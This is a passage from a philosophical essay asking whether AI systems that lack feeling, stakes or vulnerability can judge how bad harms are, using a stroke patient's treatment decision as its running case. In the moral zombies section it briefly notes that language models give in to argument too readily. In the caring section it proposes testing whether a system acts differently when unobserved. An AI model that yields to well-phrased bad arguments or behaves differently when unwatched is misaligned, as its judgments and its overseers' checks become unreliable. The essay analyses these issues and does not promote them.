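Besides testimony, Dougherty and colleagues point to other people's behavior and to resemblances between new experiences and familiar ones. Resemblance also casts doubt on the second premise. Cath argues in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees, and that some versions of Paul's argument may equivocate between them. Someone who has had bad cramps knows a little of what labor is like, and that partial knowledge may be enough to estimate its value.

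Paul's point about changing preferences still holds despite these objections, but it does not favor experienced judges. The man who has had the stroke patient's treatment knows what it is worth to someone who has been through it. If the treatment changed what he cares about, he may value it differently than she does, and his experience does not show whose valuation should count.

### Learning a scale of badness

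Torture and long labor are easy cases because everyone agrees that they are bad. But someone judging the stroke patient's case has to know roughly how bad six weeks of pain are compared with losing some years of life. Lee claims only that people who know what an experience is like can tell approximately how good or bad it is, so even the former patient's memory may not be precise enough to make that comparison.

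A judge who had felt nothing could still learn a lot about how harms compare. Suppose that most people who have had both a kidney stone and a broken wrist would rather break the wrist again, and would accept two broken wrists to avoid another stone. Anyone can record those choices, and with enough of them could rank many harms and get some idea of how much worse one is than another. This is most of the information a judge uses to weigh one harm against another.

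Choices and behavior are imperfect evidence of pain. *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters* gives the philosophers' example of "super-duper-Spartans", who are brought up never to show the pain they feel, and the opposite example of an actor who shows pain but feels none. It argues that outward signs can still be good evidence without being proof, as a high fever is evidence of flu. A patient in pain may refuse painkillers because she fears addiction, so a careful judge would consider several kinds of evidence together. People who have felt pain themselves face the same difficulty in judging whether someone else is in pain.

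For a related reason, the word "pain" on a chart is a poor guide to an experience's value. Lee notes that some pains are good, such as the burn of spicy food or the ache of a deep massage, and allows that one may have to know the whole experience to know its value. Someone who has had a deep massage sees immediately that the ache can be good, while a judge without any feelings would know of this exception only if someone had mentioned it.

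This reliance on others is the main limit of a learned scale. The scale is built from the choices and reports of people who have felt the things they compare, so if nobody had ever felt pain, there would be no scale to learn. The argument from Mary may therefore show that somebody has to have suffered before anyone can know how bad suffering is, but it doesn't rule out the judge learning this secondhand. How much of this knowledge other people's accounts can convey is a separate and partly empirical question.

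### Suffering as a teacher

Besides showing people how bad something is, suffering may change how they think. Brady (2019), in *Why Suffering Is Essential to Wisdom*, argues that it keeps a person's attention on its cause and prompts a search for reasons, until the person better understands what is at issue. It also leads people to reflect on their lives. Brady suggests that good experiences do this less, partly because thinking about them can spoil them. A man who met the love of his life by chance in a crowded pub may not want to dwell on what would have happened if he had arrived ten minutes later.

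Brady cites three studies by Weststrate and Glück, which found that people who explore difficult experiences for meaning tend to be wiser. Brady concludes that suffering is necessary for wisdom, though not sufficient. The studies do not support so strong a claim, because they link wisdom to a way of reflecting on hardship and could hardly have compared people who have suffered with people who never have. Things other than suffering can also hold attention. Parents pay close attention to a child's illness without being ill themselves, although a critic could say that they suffer too.

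In *Suffering and Virtue*, Brady argues that suffering is also essential to compassion and benevolence, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If this is right, it explains why some people want judges who have suffered, since they expect such judges to care. But a person can care and still misjudge how bad a harm is. Brady's argument is more relevant to that judgment where it draws on the philosopher Mark Johnston, who thinks that people must be affected by the horrific or the repellent to know them as such. This is close to Kahane's claim about pain, and it leaves open the same question of whether others can learn from those who were affected.

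### Death, infants and bats

Judges treat killing as one of the worst harms, though none of them has experienced death. Most people think death is bad largely because of the life it takes away. If so, they can know how bad it is by comparing two possible lives, without having to experience death. In the stroke patient's case, the judge has to weigh both the pain of the treatment and the earlier death, and a person can know only the pain from experience.

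A defender of acquaintance can fairly reply that people know from experience what death takes away, since they are alive and have enjoyed things. This reply would count against a judge who had never enjoyed anything. But the defender now accepts that people can judge a harm they have not experienced by reasoning from other experiences, so the judge needs only some relevant experience, rather than experience of the harm itself.

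Infants and animals raise a similar problem. Adults do not remember what a needle felt like when they were two weeks old, and no human has found a moth by echolocation. Thomas Nagel's paper *What is it Like to be a Bat?*, which Gertler says is the one philosophers most often compare to Jackson's, made the bat the standard example of a mind that humans cannot imagine from the inside. Yet people are confident that scalding a baby is terrible for the baby and that a torn wing is bad for a bat.

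A natural reply here too is that people extrapolate from their own pains. David Hume thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could imagine the missing shade. Similarly, someone who has torn a fingernail has some idea of how a torn wing feels. Mary had seen no colors before she left her room, so she had none to extrapolate from. This is why Véliz can allow that a man, who has felt some pain, may judge the pain of childbirth, while denying that an algorithm, which has felt none, can do so.

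The reply works better for some harms than for others. A person's own injuries help them understand the torn wing. But if a loud noise stops a bat from finding its way by echoes, human experience helps little, and a biologist would have to rely on the bat's behavior and stress hormones. A judge that had never felt anything could use the same evidence. It could also reason about the wing from the facts that injured humans report pain and that bats have similar nerves and protect the injured part. But it could not start from a case of its own, so it would have to rely entirely on others' reports to learn what the nerves and behavior are signs of.

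People with congenital insensitivity to pain provide the closest available test of whether someone can understand suffering without having undergone it. *Walking a fine line* reports a brain-imaging study in which some of the same regions responded to the sight of others' pain in these patients as in other people. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* notes that the patients also used additional frontal regions, and suggests that they may understand others' pain by working out the other person's perspective. Activity in a brain region does not show that someone has judged a pain correctly. The patients have also presumably been frightened, sick or lonely, so they have some unpleasant experience to extrapolate from. Every human being has felt something, so no study of humans can show how well a judge who had felt nothing would do.

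### What follows for AI

An AI system that feels nothing would be worse off than Mary, who had at least seen black, white and gray. If Kahane is right, it would lack some moral knowledge that anyone gains from a first burn. It might correctly state that pain is bad, but only on other people's authority. It could still gauge harms well where many people have suffered them and described them or made choices about them, and the six weeks of treatment may be such a harm. It would probably do worse on a new kind of injury, or on the pain of patients who have never been able to report anything, because it would have to extend a scale of harm that it could not check independently. That is a reason to limit what the system judges and to test it on unfamiliar cases, but it does not show that the system cannot judge harm at all.

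If the system instead has experiences unlike ours, much would depend on whether any of them are unpleasant. Mørch discusses the philosopher Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures who are conscious and intelligent and spend their lives observing the weather, never trying to do anything about it. If a machine's experiences were neutral, as one might imagine theirs to be, it would know what it is to have an experience but not what it is for one to be bad. It would be little better placed to gauge harm than a machine that felt nothing.

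If some of its states were unpleasant, then on Lee's view it could know, without being told, that some experiences are bad. The argument from Mary would no longer disqualify it. But it would understand a human patient's experience roughly as well as a human understands a bat's, and would still have to learn from people how its own bad states compare with a burn or six weeks of treatment. Like the former patient, it might also wrongly assume that whatever troubles it most must be worst for the patient, and its experience would be even less like the patient's.

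## The claim that a judge must have something to lose

Suppose an AI system learned everything about the stroke patient's pain that other people's reports can convey. Some philosophers would still not let it judge her case, because it would lose nothing and would not mind if it got the case wrong. Their objection concerns the judge's relation to the world rather than its knowledge, and it is much older than language models.

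### Computers that don't give a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland argued in a 1979 paper, *Understanding Natural Language*, that computers could not understand ordinary English because they "don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, retells his examples, including one about a friend whose white rat followed her around campus. A dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She very "sheepishly" let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to "stupid" and others to "bashful". Haugeland thought a translator could choose correctly only by appreciating her embarrassment, and that this takes a sense of oneself as someone who can be embarrassed.

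Haugeland also used a fable by Aesop in which a snake kills a farmer's son, the farmer chops off the snake's tail, and the snake bites the farmer's animals. The farmer then brings sweetmeats and offers to call it even. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and the snake will never forget its tail. Someone who only added up the losses might side with the farmer. Haugeland thought readers see the snake's point by drawing on their own involvement in life.

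This was wrong as a prediction about translation. Current language models have no trouble with "sheepishly", and they can explain why the farmer's offer is hopeless. They probably learned how embarrassment works from people who have felt it, though they may have selves that can be embarrassed.

Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, defends a version of the argument in which understanding requires caring about the world and being able to take responsibility. On this view, even a perfect translation would not show that a model understood the story. But if a system can translate perfectly without understanding, its lack of understanding is not yet a reason to expect bad verdicts from it.

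### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith took up Haugeland's phrase in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smith distinguished reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgment, which he defined as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". In the tribute *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Mitchell counts winning medals in mathematics competitions, predicting protein structures and holding fluent conversations as reckoning.

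Suppose hospital software calculates a dose from a chart that gives the patient's weight as 60 kilograms. If she weighs 90, the dose will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. A nurse with judgment knows that the chart may not match the patient, cares whether it does, and checks when it seems not to. Smith required a judge to distinguish appearance from reality, and added that the difference "must matter, to it". He did not limit judgment to humans, but he thought no approach to AI had begun to work out how to build it. Mitchell thinks this is still true.

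Smith used "dispassionate" to mean fair and open-minded, not indifferent, and he spoke of a "dispassionate passion". Although the word makes his judge sound like the software that Giubilini and Savulescu propose, the judge cares about getting the stroke patient's case right while gaining nothing from either answer. A judge can therefore be disinterested and committed at the same time.

Smith feared that people would use reckoning where a situation needs judgment, and that reckoning would impress them so much that they would stop expecting anything more of one another. The first fear is hard to act on, because he presented judgment as something to aspire to and admitted that even humans often fall short of it. A doctor at the end of a night shift may follow a protocol without thinking about the patient. People's capacity for judgment is therefore a weak reason to leave a decision to them.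 One would also have to know how often they exercise it, and whether their lapses do more damage than a machine's mistakes.

The distinction also does not settle which hospital tasks need judgment. Calculating a dose does not, and deciding whether to continue treatment presumably does, but much of medicine lies in between. The boundary has moved before. In the eighteenth century, people regarded great feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, but arithmetic came to be seen as mindless once machines could do it. Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, may not accept that there is a boundary. On their view, a machine that predicted consequences accurately enough would need no further commitment to the world. Smith assumed without argument that they are wrong.

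### Bearing the consequences

Smith wanted a judge to whom errors matter. People who say a judge needs "skin in the game" may mean the same thing, or they may mean that the judge must suffer for mistakes or be a living thing that can die. A judge can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb popularized the phrase "skin in the game" with his 2018 book of that title. He argues that people who make decisions for others should share the risks. One of his examples is the Code of Hammurabi, which punished a builder with death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows better than any inspector where he skimped on the foundations. The threat gives him a reason to use that knowledge and be honest about it, but it does not add to what he knows about building.

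Taleb also thinks that shared risk improves knowledge, because bad pilots crash and good ones go on flying. This improves the profession by removing its worst members. The same process would work just as well on software if hospitals discarded programs that made serious errors, whether or not the programs cared about being discarded.

The requirement that a judge bear the consequences therefore has most to do with authority, since it identifies someone who will suffer for a bad decision. It may also make a judge look harder for harms and weigh them more carefully, though how much it does so is an empirical question. It does little to help a judge gauge how bad a harm is. For example, a doctor who could lose her license over the stroke patient's treatment does not learn from that risk how much the treatment hurts.

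A judge can be right without bearing the consequences of the judgment. A historian who condemns a massacre from four centuries ago may be correct, even though a mistaken verdict would not hurt the historian. In the stroke patient's case, the consequences fall mainly on the patient, who cannot speak. A nephew who stands to inherit her house also has something to lose, but most people would see that as a reason to keep him out of the decision.

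### Caring about something

People can care about an outcome without having anything to lose from it. A nurse may worry about a patient all night, then go off shift and never learn what happened.

Caring helps most with noticing. Véliz quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who writes that a person unable to feel would face options "without salience", all "on an equal footing". Someone who did not care about the stroke patient could read her whole chart and never wonder whether she is ashamed when strangers wash her. Caring also affects weighing, since a person indifferent to the patient's pain may give it no weight even after estimating it correctly. It helps less with gauging, because a devoted daughter may mistake every wince for agony.

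The historian cares whether the massacre was wrong, so the example does not show that someone can judge without caring. Whether caring has to be felt is a harder question. Philosophers who think it has to be felt often argue that feeling arises from being alive.

### From staying alive to mattering

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, also says that living things have "skin in the game", but means that they constantly work to stay alive. For example, they have to keep their temperature and blood chemistry within survivable limits, a process called homeostasis. On Seth's account, the brain predicts the signals it should receive from the body and acts to make those predictions come true. These predictions serve mainly to keep the body alive, whereas predictions about the outside world serve mainly to find out what is there. Seth suggests that this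 difference is why emotions feel good or bad while sight presents objects in space.

Even single cells maintain themselves by continually rebuilding the material they are made of. A computer does not make itself, just as a car factory makes cars but not itself. Seth concludes that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and presents this view to general readers in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026).

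This is a theory of consciousness, and Seth does not offer it as a theory of moral judgment. To use it against AI judges, one would have to argue something like this:

1. Only living things are conscious.
2. Things matter only to conscious beings.
3. Judging harm well requires that things matter to the judge.
4. So only living things can judge harm well.

Seth argues for premise 1. Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Seth also allows that life need not be based on carbon. Engineers are already trying to give machines needs of their own, as Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*.

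Even if premises 1 and 2 are true, they give little support to premise 3. Self-maintenance makes a living thing's own survival matter to it. A tapeworm's survival is at stake as much as a nurse's is, but a tapeworm can't judge harm. Concern for someone else's survival must come from another source, such as raising children or living with other people. Being alive is therefore most relevant to gauging because, if Seth is right, it allows a judge to have some states that feel bad, but it gives no reason to expect that the judge will notice such states in anyone else.

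Seth's discussion of simulation also bears on premise 3. A computer that simulates a rainstorm does not get anything wet, and a computer that simulated a brain might likewise not be conscious. But a computer that plays chess does play at least a version of chess. Seth explains the difference by saying that intelligence is broadly about doing, so a good enough simulation of it may count as the real thing. A machine could therefore judge harm without being alive if judging harm is a matter of reaching sound verdicts, but perhaps not if it consists partly in feeling how serious a harm is.

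### Moral zombies

Véliz thinks that moral agency depends on feeling. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombie would give to charity, protect people from injustice and sometimes betray its friends, without feeling empathy or guilt. Véliz argues that algorithms are a limited version of this, since they feel nothing but make decisions that people used to make.

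Véliz holds that an agent can change what it does in response to reasons only if it can feel moved by them, and that for a system without feelings, values are just "items on a list". Suppose a moral zombie is standing on a woman's foot, and she asks it to move because it is hurting her. It moves, but Véliz doubts that it did so for the reason she gave, because it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, without knowing what aching arms feel like or wanting to relieve them.

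Véliz's most realistic example is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality private colleges in the United States. It searches for people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. It does not evaluate whether preying on them is wrong, and it cannot resign in protest. This describes such software fairly, but Véliz also says nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. People now argue with language models every day, and the models often change their answers, sometimes too readily.

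Véliz could reply that a model responds to the wording of an argument and not to the reason it expresses. If so, the model should give in to bad arguments that are well phrased and ignore good ones that are clumsily phrased. Researchers can test for this, and a model that failed the test would be a poor judge. A true moral zombie would pass, because by definition it behaves exactly as a person would. It might not deserve praise for its verdicts, but they would be as sound as a person's, and the stroke patient would be no worse off for relying on them.

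### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related argument in 2015. As Semler reports it, they held that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules, so nobody can program a machine to deliberate morally. They also suggested that moral judgment may require felt experience. Jenkins and Purves later claimed, in work with Brian Talbot, that robots cannot act for reasons because they are not conscious.

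Semler replies that the difficulty of writing rules is a problem for one way of programming machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. Developers also train language models on examples rather than writing rules for them. This training does not guarantee that a model will get new cases right, but people who learned morality from examples also get new cases wrong.

The claim about reasons needs a separate answer. If the nephew tells the doctors to stop treatment because he wants the house, and his aunt would have chosen to stop, he has given the right answer for a bad reason. He deserves no credit for it, and nobody should ask him about the next patient, because his greed matched her wishes only by luck. But whether he deserves credit is a separate question from whether his judgments are reliable. An AI system might deserve no credit for any of its answers, yet if it reached them from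 considerations that bear on the patient's welfare, its success would not be luck.

Véliz and Semler also disagree about psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can report what other people think is wrong, but feel little guilt or sympathy. Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence does not guarantee moral agency, and cites research linking their callousness to a high tolerance for pain. Semler thinks they might simply be bad moral agents who understand morality but are not moved by it, or that their problem may be poor self-control. If either of Semler's explanations is right, a psychopath could describe a harm accurately and then inflict it. That would be a good reason not to give him power over a patient, but it would not show that his description was wrong.

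### Whether caring must be felt

Semler argues that something could care in the relevant sense without feeling anything. On a common view, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. Someone who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard will look for one, and wanting it need not feel like anything. A system without consciousness could want other people to be well off in the same way. Semler adds that it might have more desires about other people's welfare than about its own, since satisfying selfish desires would give it no pleasure.

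Everyday talk about caring partly supports this. A father who gets up for a crying baby at four in the morning may feel nothing except tiredness. We still say he cares, because he gets up every night, notices when the cry sounds different, and would give up a good deal to keep the child safe. Stewart worried that an AI's loving behavior would stop as soon as its calculations came out differently. That worry is about stability, and feelings are not especially stable either, since someone moved to tears by one patient may forget the next.

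If caring is a stable disposition, people can test for it by checking whether a system brings up a patient's discomfort when nobody has asked about it, whether it still does so when this slows down a task, and whether it treats patients the same way when it has no sign that anyone is watching. The philosopher Alison Hills, whom Semler cites, offers similar tests for moral understanding, none of which refers to feeling. They include explaining in one's own words why something is wrong and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case.

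Véliz answers that these abilities depend on some experience of pleasure and pain. Semler doubts that such experience explains much. A woman who has been sad cannot claim on that basis to understand depression, and someone with depression could fairly object if she did. This shows that ordinary sadness is not enough for understanding depression, but not that she could understand it just as well if she had never felt anything.

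Semler admits that the case is partly speculative, because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) also denies that present AI systems have the mental states that intentional action requires, and finds only minimal moral competence in them. On that view, the AI system at the stroke patient's bedside does not care about her, even in the sense that requires no feeling. This failing does not come from a lack of feeling, and better systems might not share it.

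### Standing behind a decision

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that attempts to build ethics into machines rest on a mistaken idea of ethics, in which a moral problem has one answer that any competent party could work out. Sparrow imagines a son who must decide whether his father should stay on life support. According to BioEdge (2025), Sparrow holds that the son's character and life history are part of the problem he faces, so a stranger with the same facts would face a different problem. On this view, a machine could imitate the son's behavior but could never decide as a son.

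Sparrow also thinks that moral advice depends on who gives it. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that people can stand behind their words because their lives show whether they understand what they are talking about, and their faces and bodies show whether they mean it. A machine has no such life, and it cannot feel remorse, which Sparrow considers necessary for making serious moral decisions.

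The son may well owe his father something that no stranger does. But the doctor is not the stroke patient's son either, and hospitals regularly let doctors decide when there is no family. Sparrow's example shows that some decisions belong to particular people, but not that an outsider would misjudge how much the father is suffering.

The prospect of remorse makes people careful, and the experience of it changes how they behave afterwards. Software could achieve both effects in another way, for example by checking its answers before giving them and revising its methods after an error. But when a doctor goes back to a family and says she is sorry, she also acknowledges that she wronged them. An apology from a system that regrets nothing would not do this. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) report that most critics who have considered the matter think responsibility for what machines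 do must always rest with a human being.

Semler's thesis reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Semler argues that handing moral decisions to present AI systems is wrong even when their answers are reliable and accurate, because it replaces a moral action with mere behavior. On Semler's view, when software stops a patient's treatment, nobody has acted for a reason, as a doctor stopping it would have.

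That is a real loss, but it has to be weighed against the patient's interest in getting the right treatment. If the software predicted her wishes much more accurately than her doctors could, refusing to consult it would protect the moral character of the decision but make her less likely to get the treatment she would have wanted. The hospital can avoid most of this conflict by using the software only for advice. A doctor can treat its prediction as one weighty reason among others, as Lange recommends, and then make the decision and answer for it. The arrangement fails if the doctor approves whatever the software suggests without judging the case.

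## Vulnerability and dependence in care ethics

Unlike the software that advises her, the doctor responsible for the stroke patient's treatment could one day have a stroke herself and need strangers to feed her. Care ethicists start from this kind of dependence, whereas most moral theories start from independent adults who deal with one another as equals. If care ethicists are right, a judge that has never needed care may lack something that every human judge has.

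### Amy, Jake and the stolen drug

The psychologist Carol Gilligan came to care ethics by disputing how her mentor, Lawrence Kohlberg, scored moral reasoning. Kohlberg held that people mature by moving toward universal principles, and girls scored lower than boys on his scale. He asked children whether a man named Heinz should steal an overpriced drug to save his sick wife. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* describes two answers. Jake treated the question as a math problem in which the right to life outweighs the right to property, so Heinz should steal. Amy worried that Heinz would go to prison and leave his wife in a new predicament, and she expected the druggist to help once someone explained the situation. Gilligan argued that Amy's reasoning was different from Jake's but no less mature.

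Critics object that Gilligan drew conclusions about men and women from narrow samples, such as students at elite colleges. Vanessa Siddle Walker and John Snarey add that the best answer may change if Heinz is Black, because Black men in the United States are more likely to be arrested and punished severely. Their point counts against a simple contrast between male and female reasoning, but it supports Amy, because the risk of prison is a real harm that Jake leaves out when he ranks rights.

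Gilligan (2014), in *Moral Injury and the Ethic of Care*, describes Amy's voice, which she once treated as feminine, as a human voice that joins thought with emotion. She thinks people hear it only if they listen before they classify. Her example comes from Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans. One veteran's patrol killed fishermen and children because of an intelligence error, then watched officers hand out medals for it. Shay noticed that professionals often classified such stories without really listening, like museum visitors who name the style of each painting and never look at it. A clinician who heard only symptoms of trauma would miss that the man's superiors had rewarded something he knew was wrong. Shay was describing trained people, but software that classifies patients could easily make the same mistake.

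### How carers learn what someone needs

In *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*, Noddings explains how listening leads to care. The carer puts her own projects aside and quiets her own values until she has heard what the other person is going through. What she hears moves her to respond. The other person then acknowledges the response, perhaps only with a sigh of relief. If this never happens, Noddings does not count the relation as a caring one. Noddings contrasts teachers who decide what their students need before meeting them with teachers who find out by listening, though both want the best for their students.

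The carer also learns from the acknowledgment whether she understood the need correctly. The stroke patient can acknowledge very little, though a nurse who turns her every day may notice that the patient breathes more easily on one side. Nobody at the bedside gets much correction, which is a problem for both the nurse and the AI system.

Noddings distinguishes caring from caregiving, which is a kind of work. Nurse Ratched in *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest* does the work without caring. The philosopher Virginia Held likewise holds that care expresses attitudes and relationships, and she asks what society would look like if people modeled it on the relationship between mothers and children instead of on contracts between equals.

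Kittay (2011), in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, draws on life with her daughter Sesha, then 40, who has severe intellectual disability, cannot speak and needs help with everything. Sesha loves music, bathing, good food and people. Kittay says she learned the value of care from Sesha and Sesha's caregivers. She also claims that a carer without a caring attitude lacks the open responsiveness needed to understand what the other person requires. For example, a helper without that attitude might follow the bathing schedule exactly and never discover that Sesha enjoys the bath.

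### Dependence as the normal condition

Many disabled people distrust care ethics' emphasis on dependence. Michael Oliver argued that economic, political and social forces create much of this dependence. Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, defined independence as making one's own decisions, even when an assistant does the physical tasks.

Kittay agrees that society creates many unnecessary dependencies. But she thinks independence is even more of a social creation, since everyone relies on others in infancy and illness. Praising independence, in her view, leaves out people like Sesha, who will never make the decisions Heumann had in mind. It also hides the people who do the washing and dressing. University of Waterloo's *Kittay's critique of Rawls* describes everyone as vulnerable in two ways, since anyone may at any moment fall ill or have to look after someone else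 who does.

Alasdair MacIntyre made a related argument in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that people are animals who start life helpless, often end it that way, and learn to reason for themselves only because others feed, teach and correct them. Kittay borrows his phrase "the virtues of acknowledged dependency" for what Sesha taught her. Martha Fineman applies a similar idea to law. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) explains that she wants legal theory to start from a vulnerable subject because no one fits liberal theory's description of an autonomous subject.

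If everyone is vulnerable, the word may seem too broad to help anyone decide whom to protect. Xu and colleagues use a classification by Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds that separates three sources of vulnerability:

- Inherent vulnerability belongs to the human condition. Anyone can have a stroke.
- Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. A widower who lives alone may have nobody to notice that he has stopped eating.
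- Pathogenic vulnerability comes from attempts to help. A companion chatbot meant to relieve his loneliness may take the place of friends who would have relieved it better.

One person can be vulnerable in all these ways, and the mix changes over time. Xu and colleagues point out that someone who is secure in January may not be in March, after a diagnosis or a divorce. They therefore want AI systems to respond to the situation a conversation reveals rather than to a permanent label such as "elderly". Their proposal assumes that a system can use what people say and do to recognize vulnerability it does not share. This is plausible for open distress, but less so for a teenager whose expectations of friendship are changing unnoticed. Xu and colleagues accept that in such cases age may be the only warning sign.

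### What vulnerability obliges and what it teaches

Care ethics contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that vulnerability grounds duties. People owe a stroke patient care because she needs it and they can provide it. The second is that sharing vulnerability gives knowledge. People understand what they owe her because they too can be hurt and need help.

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Robert Goodin argued that special duties, such as those of parents to their children and doctors to their patients, arise because one person's interests depend heavily on what another does. Many philosophers instead trace these duties to promises or roles that people accept. Goodin concluded that people also have duties to foreigners and future generations, whom present choices can harm even though no one has promised them anything.

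The claim about knowledge does not follow. Goodin's duty depends on the patient's need and the helper's power to help, not on the helper's own vulnerability. A lifeguard who could not drown would have at least as strong a duty to rescue a struggling swimmer as any other lifeguard, since the rescue would put her in no danger and she could see that he was going under. A former patient on another continent may also know just what the stroke patient needs but have no duty to provide it, because she is unable to.

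Anyone who wants to disqualify an AI judge for being invulnerable therefore has to defend the claim about knowledge separately. Kittay's example gives it only partial support. She does not share Sesha's disabilities, and she learned what Sesha enjoys by living with her and paying attention for forty years. Noddings also describes knowledge that comes from attention, and she asks carers to set their own values aside while they listen, which would make little sense if those values were the source of the knowledge. These examples suggest that a judge needs to have paid long and close attention to the person, which a stranger who has been just as ill may not have done.

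A care ethicist could reply that only a vulnerable being can give that kind of attention. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noddings traces ethical action partly to the memory of being cared for, and no language model has that memory. But she uses the memory to explain why people act, and someone can want to help without knowing how. Wanting to help may still make a carer look longer. Researchers could test whether software can look as long without such a memory.

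### Partiality and power

The attention that teaches a carer about one person can make her neglect others. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that people in rich countries do wrong if they give less than 1 percent of their income to relieve the worst poverty. Noddings refuses to condemn people who give less, since they may face family medical bills or a dog may need an expensive operation. She allows the dog's owner to pay for the operation, even though the money might save a child in Africa, because the owner took personal responsibility for that dog.

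*Starving Children in Africa* (Cassidy, 2005) quotes Noddings as writing that "we are not obliged to care for starving children in Africa". She later accepted a stronger obligation to care about distant people and suggested that governments should meet it through taxes. Taxes are a sensible way to raise the money, but by proposing them she seems to concede that carers need help from something less personal. Care ethics is much better at noticing harms than at weighing them between people. A nurse may know a stroke patient's needs better than anyone and still be a poor judge of whether that patient or a stranger should get the last bed in intensive care.

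Carers also have power over the people they know best. Kittay notes that most people never meet the farmers who feed them, but someone who needs help to wash and dress has to live with the helper, who controls the small details of the day. Kittay grants that this can be oppressive. Clifford (2013), in *When Care and Violence Converge*, draws on the philosopher Judith Butler to argue that violence underlies practices of care, and that people are too opaque, even to themselves, for anyone to be sure what they need.

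This also complicates Kittay's claim to knowledge. Sesha cannot say whether her mother has understood her. Forty years of smiles are good evidence that she enjoys music and baths, but a carer's other interpretations are hard to check, and the carer may come to see whatever makes the work bearable. Kittay's answer to domination is a relationship of respect and cooperation, and she says that what a carer provides counts as care only if it suits the person receiving it. That is a good standard, but somebody has to judge whether the carer has met it. An outsider with less knowledge and no power over the household may be able to help, and an AI system could be that outsider if it did not simply learn the carer's account.

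### Ethical know-how

In December 2026 the psychologist M. J. Crockett, in *What AI Can't Know*, argued from Buddhist ethics that compassion cannot be programmed. On Crockett's view, ethical wisdom is embodied and relational, a kind of know-how that people cultivate "warm hand to warm hand". The essay appeared after a chatbot had been ordained as a Zen priest and some Buddhist teachers had hired companies to build digital avatars of themselves. Crockett acknowledges the appeal of an AI teacher that could quote any sutra at any hour, since people are forgetful, rash and easily tempted.

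Reading does not give someone know-how, just as it does not give Mary the abilities that Lewis thinks she gains when she first sees red. If goodness is a skill like cooking, a model that has read every Buddhist text may have the recipes without the skill. Crockett also distrusts the search for perfect right answers, and Buddhist teachers often respond to that search with more questions.

The comparison with cooking has limits because language models get a sort of practice from feedback on their answers in training, though only in answering and not in sitting with someone who is afraid. A nurse who can wash the stroke patient without shaming her has a skill that no chatbot has. The nurse may also learn things by touch that the chart omits, such as where the patient flinches. But she can report the flinch, and a doctor or an AI system can then take it into account. Washing the patient requires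 the nurse's skill, but a judgment about treatment may need only a report from someone who has it.

Crockett's most affecting example of presence is an afternoon spent lying in the grass under some aspens with the Zen teacher Joan Halifax, a few days before Halifax had heart surgery. Crockett was distracted, and worried for weeks afterwards about having squandered their last moments together. "You can't lie in the grass with a chatbot," Crockett writes. This is true, and people near death may want such company more than advice. That is a reason not to leave the stroke patient alone with a machine, however accurate its information about her treatment.

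### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, assumes for the sake of argument that the AI system gets the answer right. Suppose software sentences a man to life in prison, and human experts agree with the sentence. Susienka thinks he still has a complaint:

1. Judges and doctors owe recognition respect to the people they decide about. This is the respect, described by the philosopher Stephen Darwall, that everyone deserves simply as a person.
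2. In life-altering decisions, showing this respect requires someone to bear the moral weight. That person must endorse the decision as their own, knowing what it will do to this particular life.
3. An AI system cannot bear that weight.
4. So a person whose case an AI system decides does not get the respect that others owe them, even if the decision is correct.

For premise 3, Susienka says that AI systems lack self-consciousness and emotion and do not share human vulnerability, and that even a system that could bear the weight would lack the obligations people have to one another. Susienka also objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others, when each person deserves to be judged on their own case, and says that probabilities give no information about an individual. This last claim is too strong, since a patient would want to know that a treatment fails nine times in ten,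 and doctors rely on such figures too. A language model that reads the patient's chart and old messages also uses information specific to her.

People often fail to meet the standard in premise 2. For example, a judge who sentences forty defendants in a morning may barely look at them. Susienka can say that this judge wrongs them too, but then a defendant judged by a human has only a chance of being respected.

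Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants the public to debate which ones. The most likely are cases about liberty, health and relationships. Having a person sign off on the software's output may not be enough, because supervisors face pressure to go along with it. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls these supervisors "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

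The argument is about who has the authority to decide. Its premise is that the AI system judges harm well, so it cannot show that the system judges badly. A man's friends may know better than he does whom he should marry, but the choice is still his. Similarly, a patient may be entitled to have her doctor decide, even if software is better at identifying what would help her.

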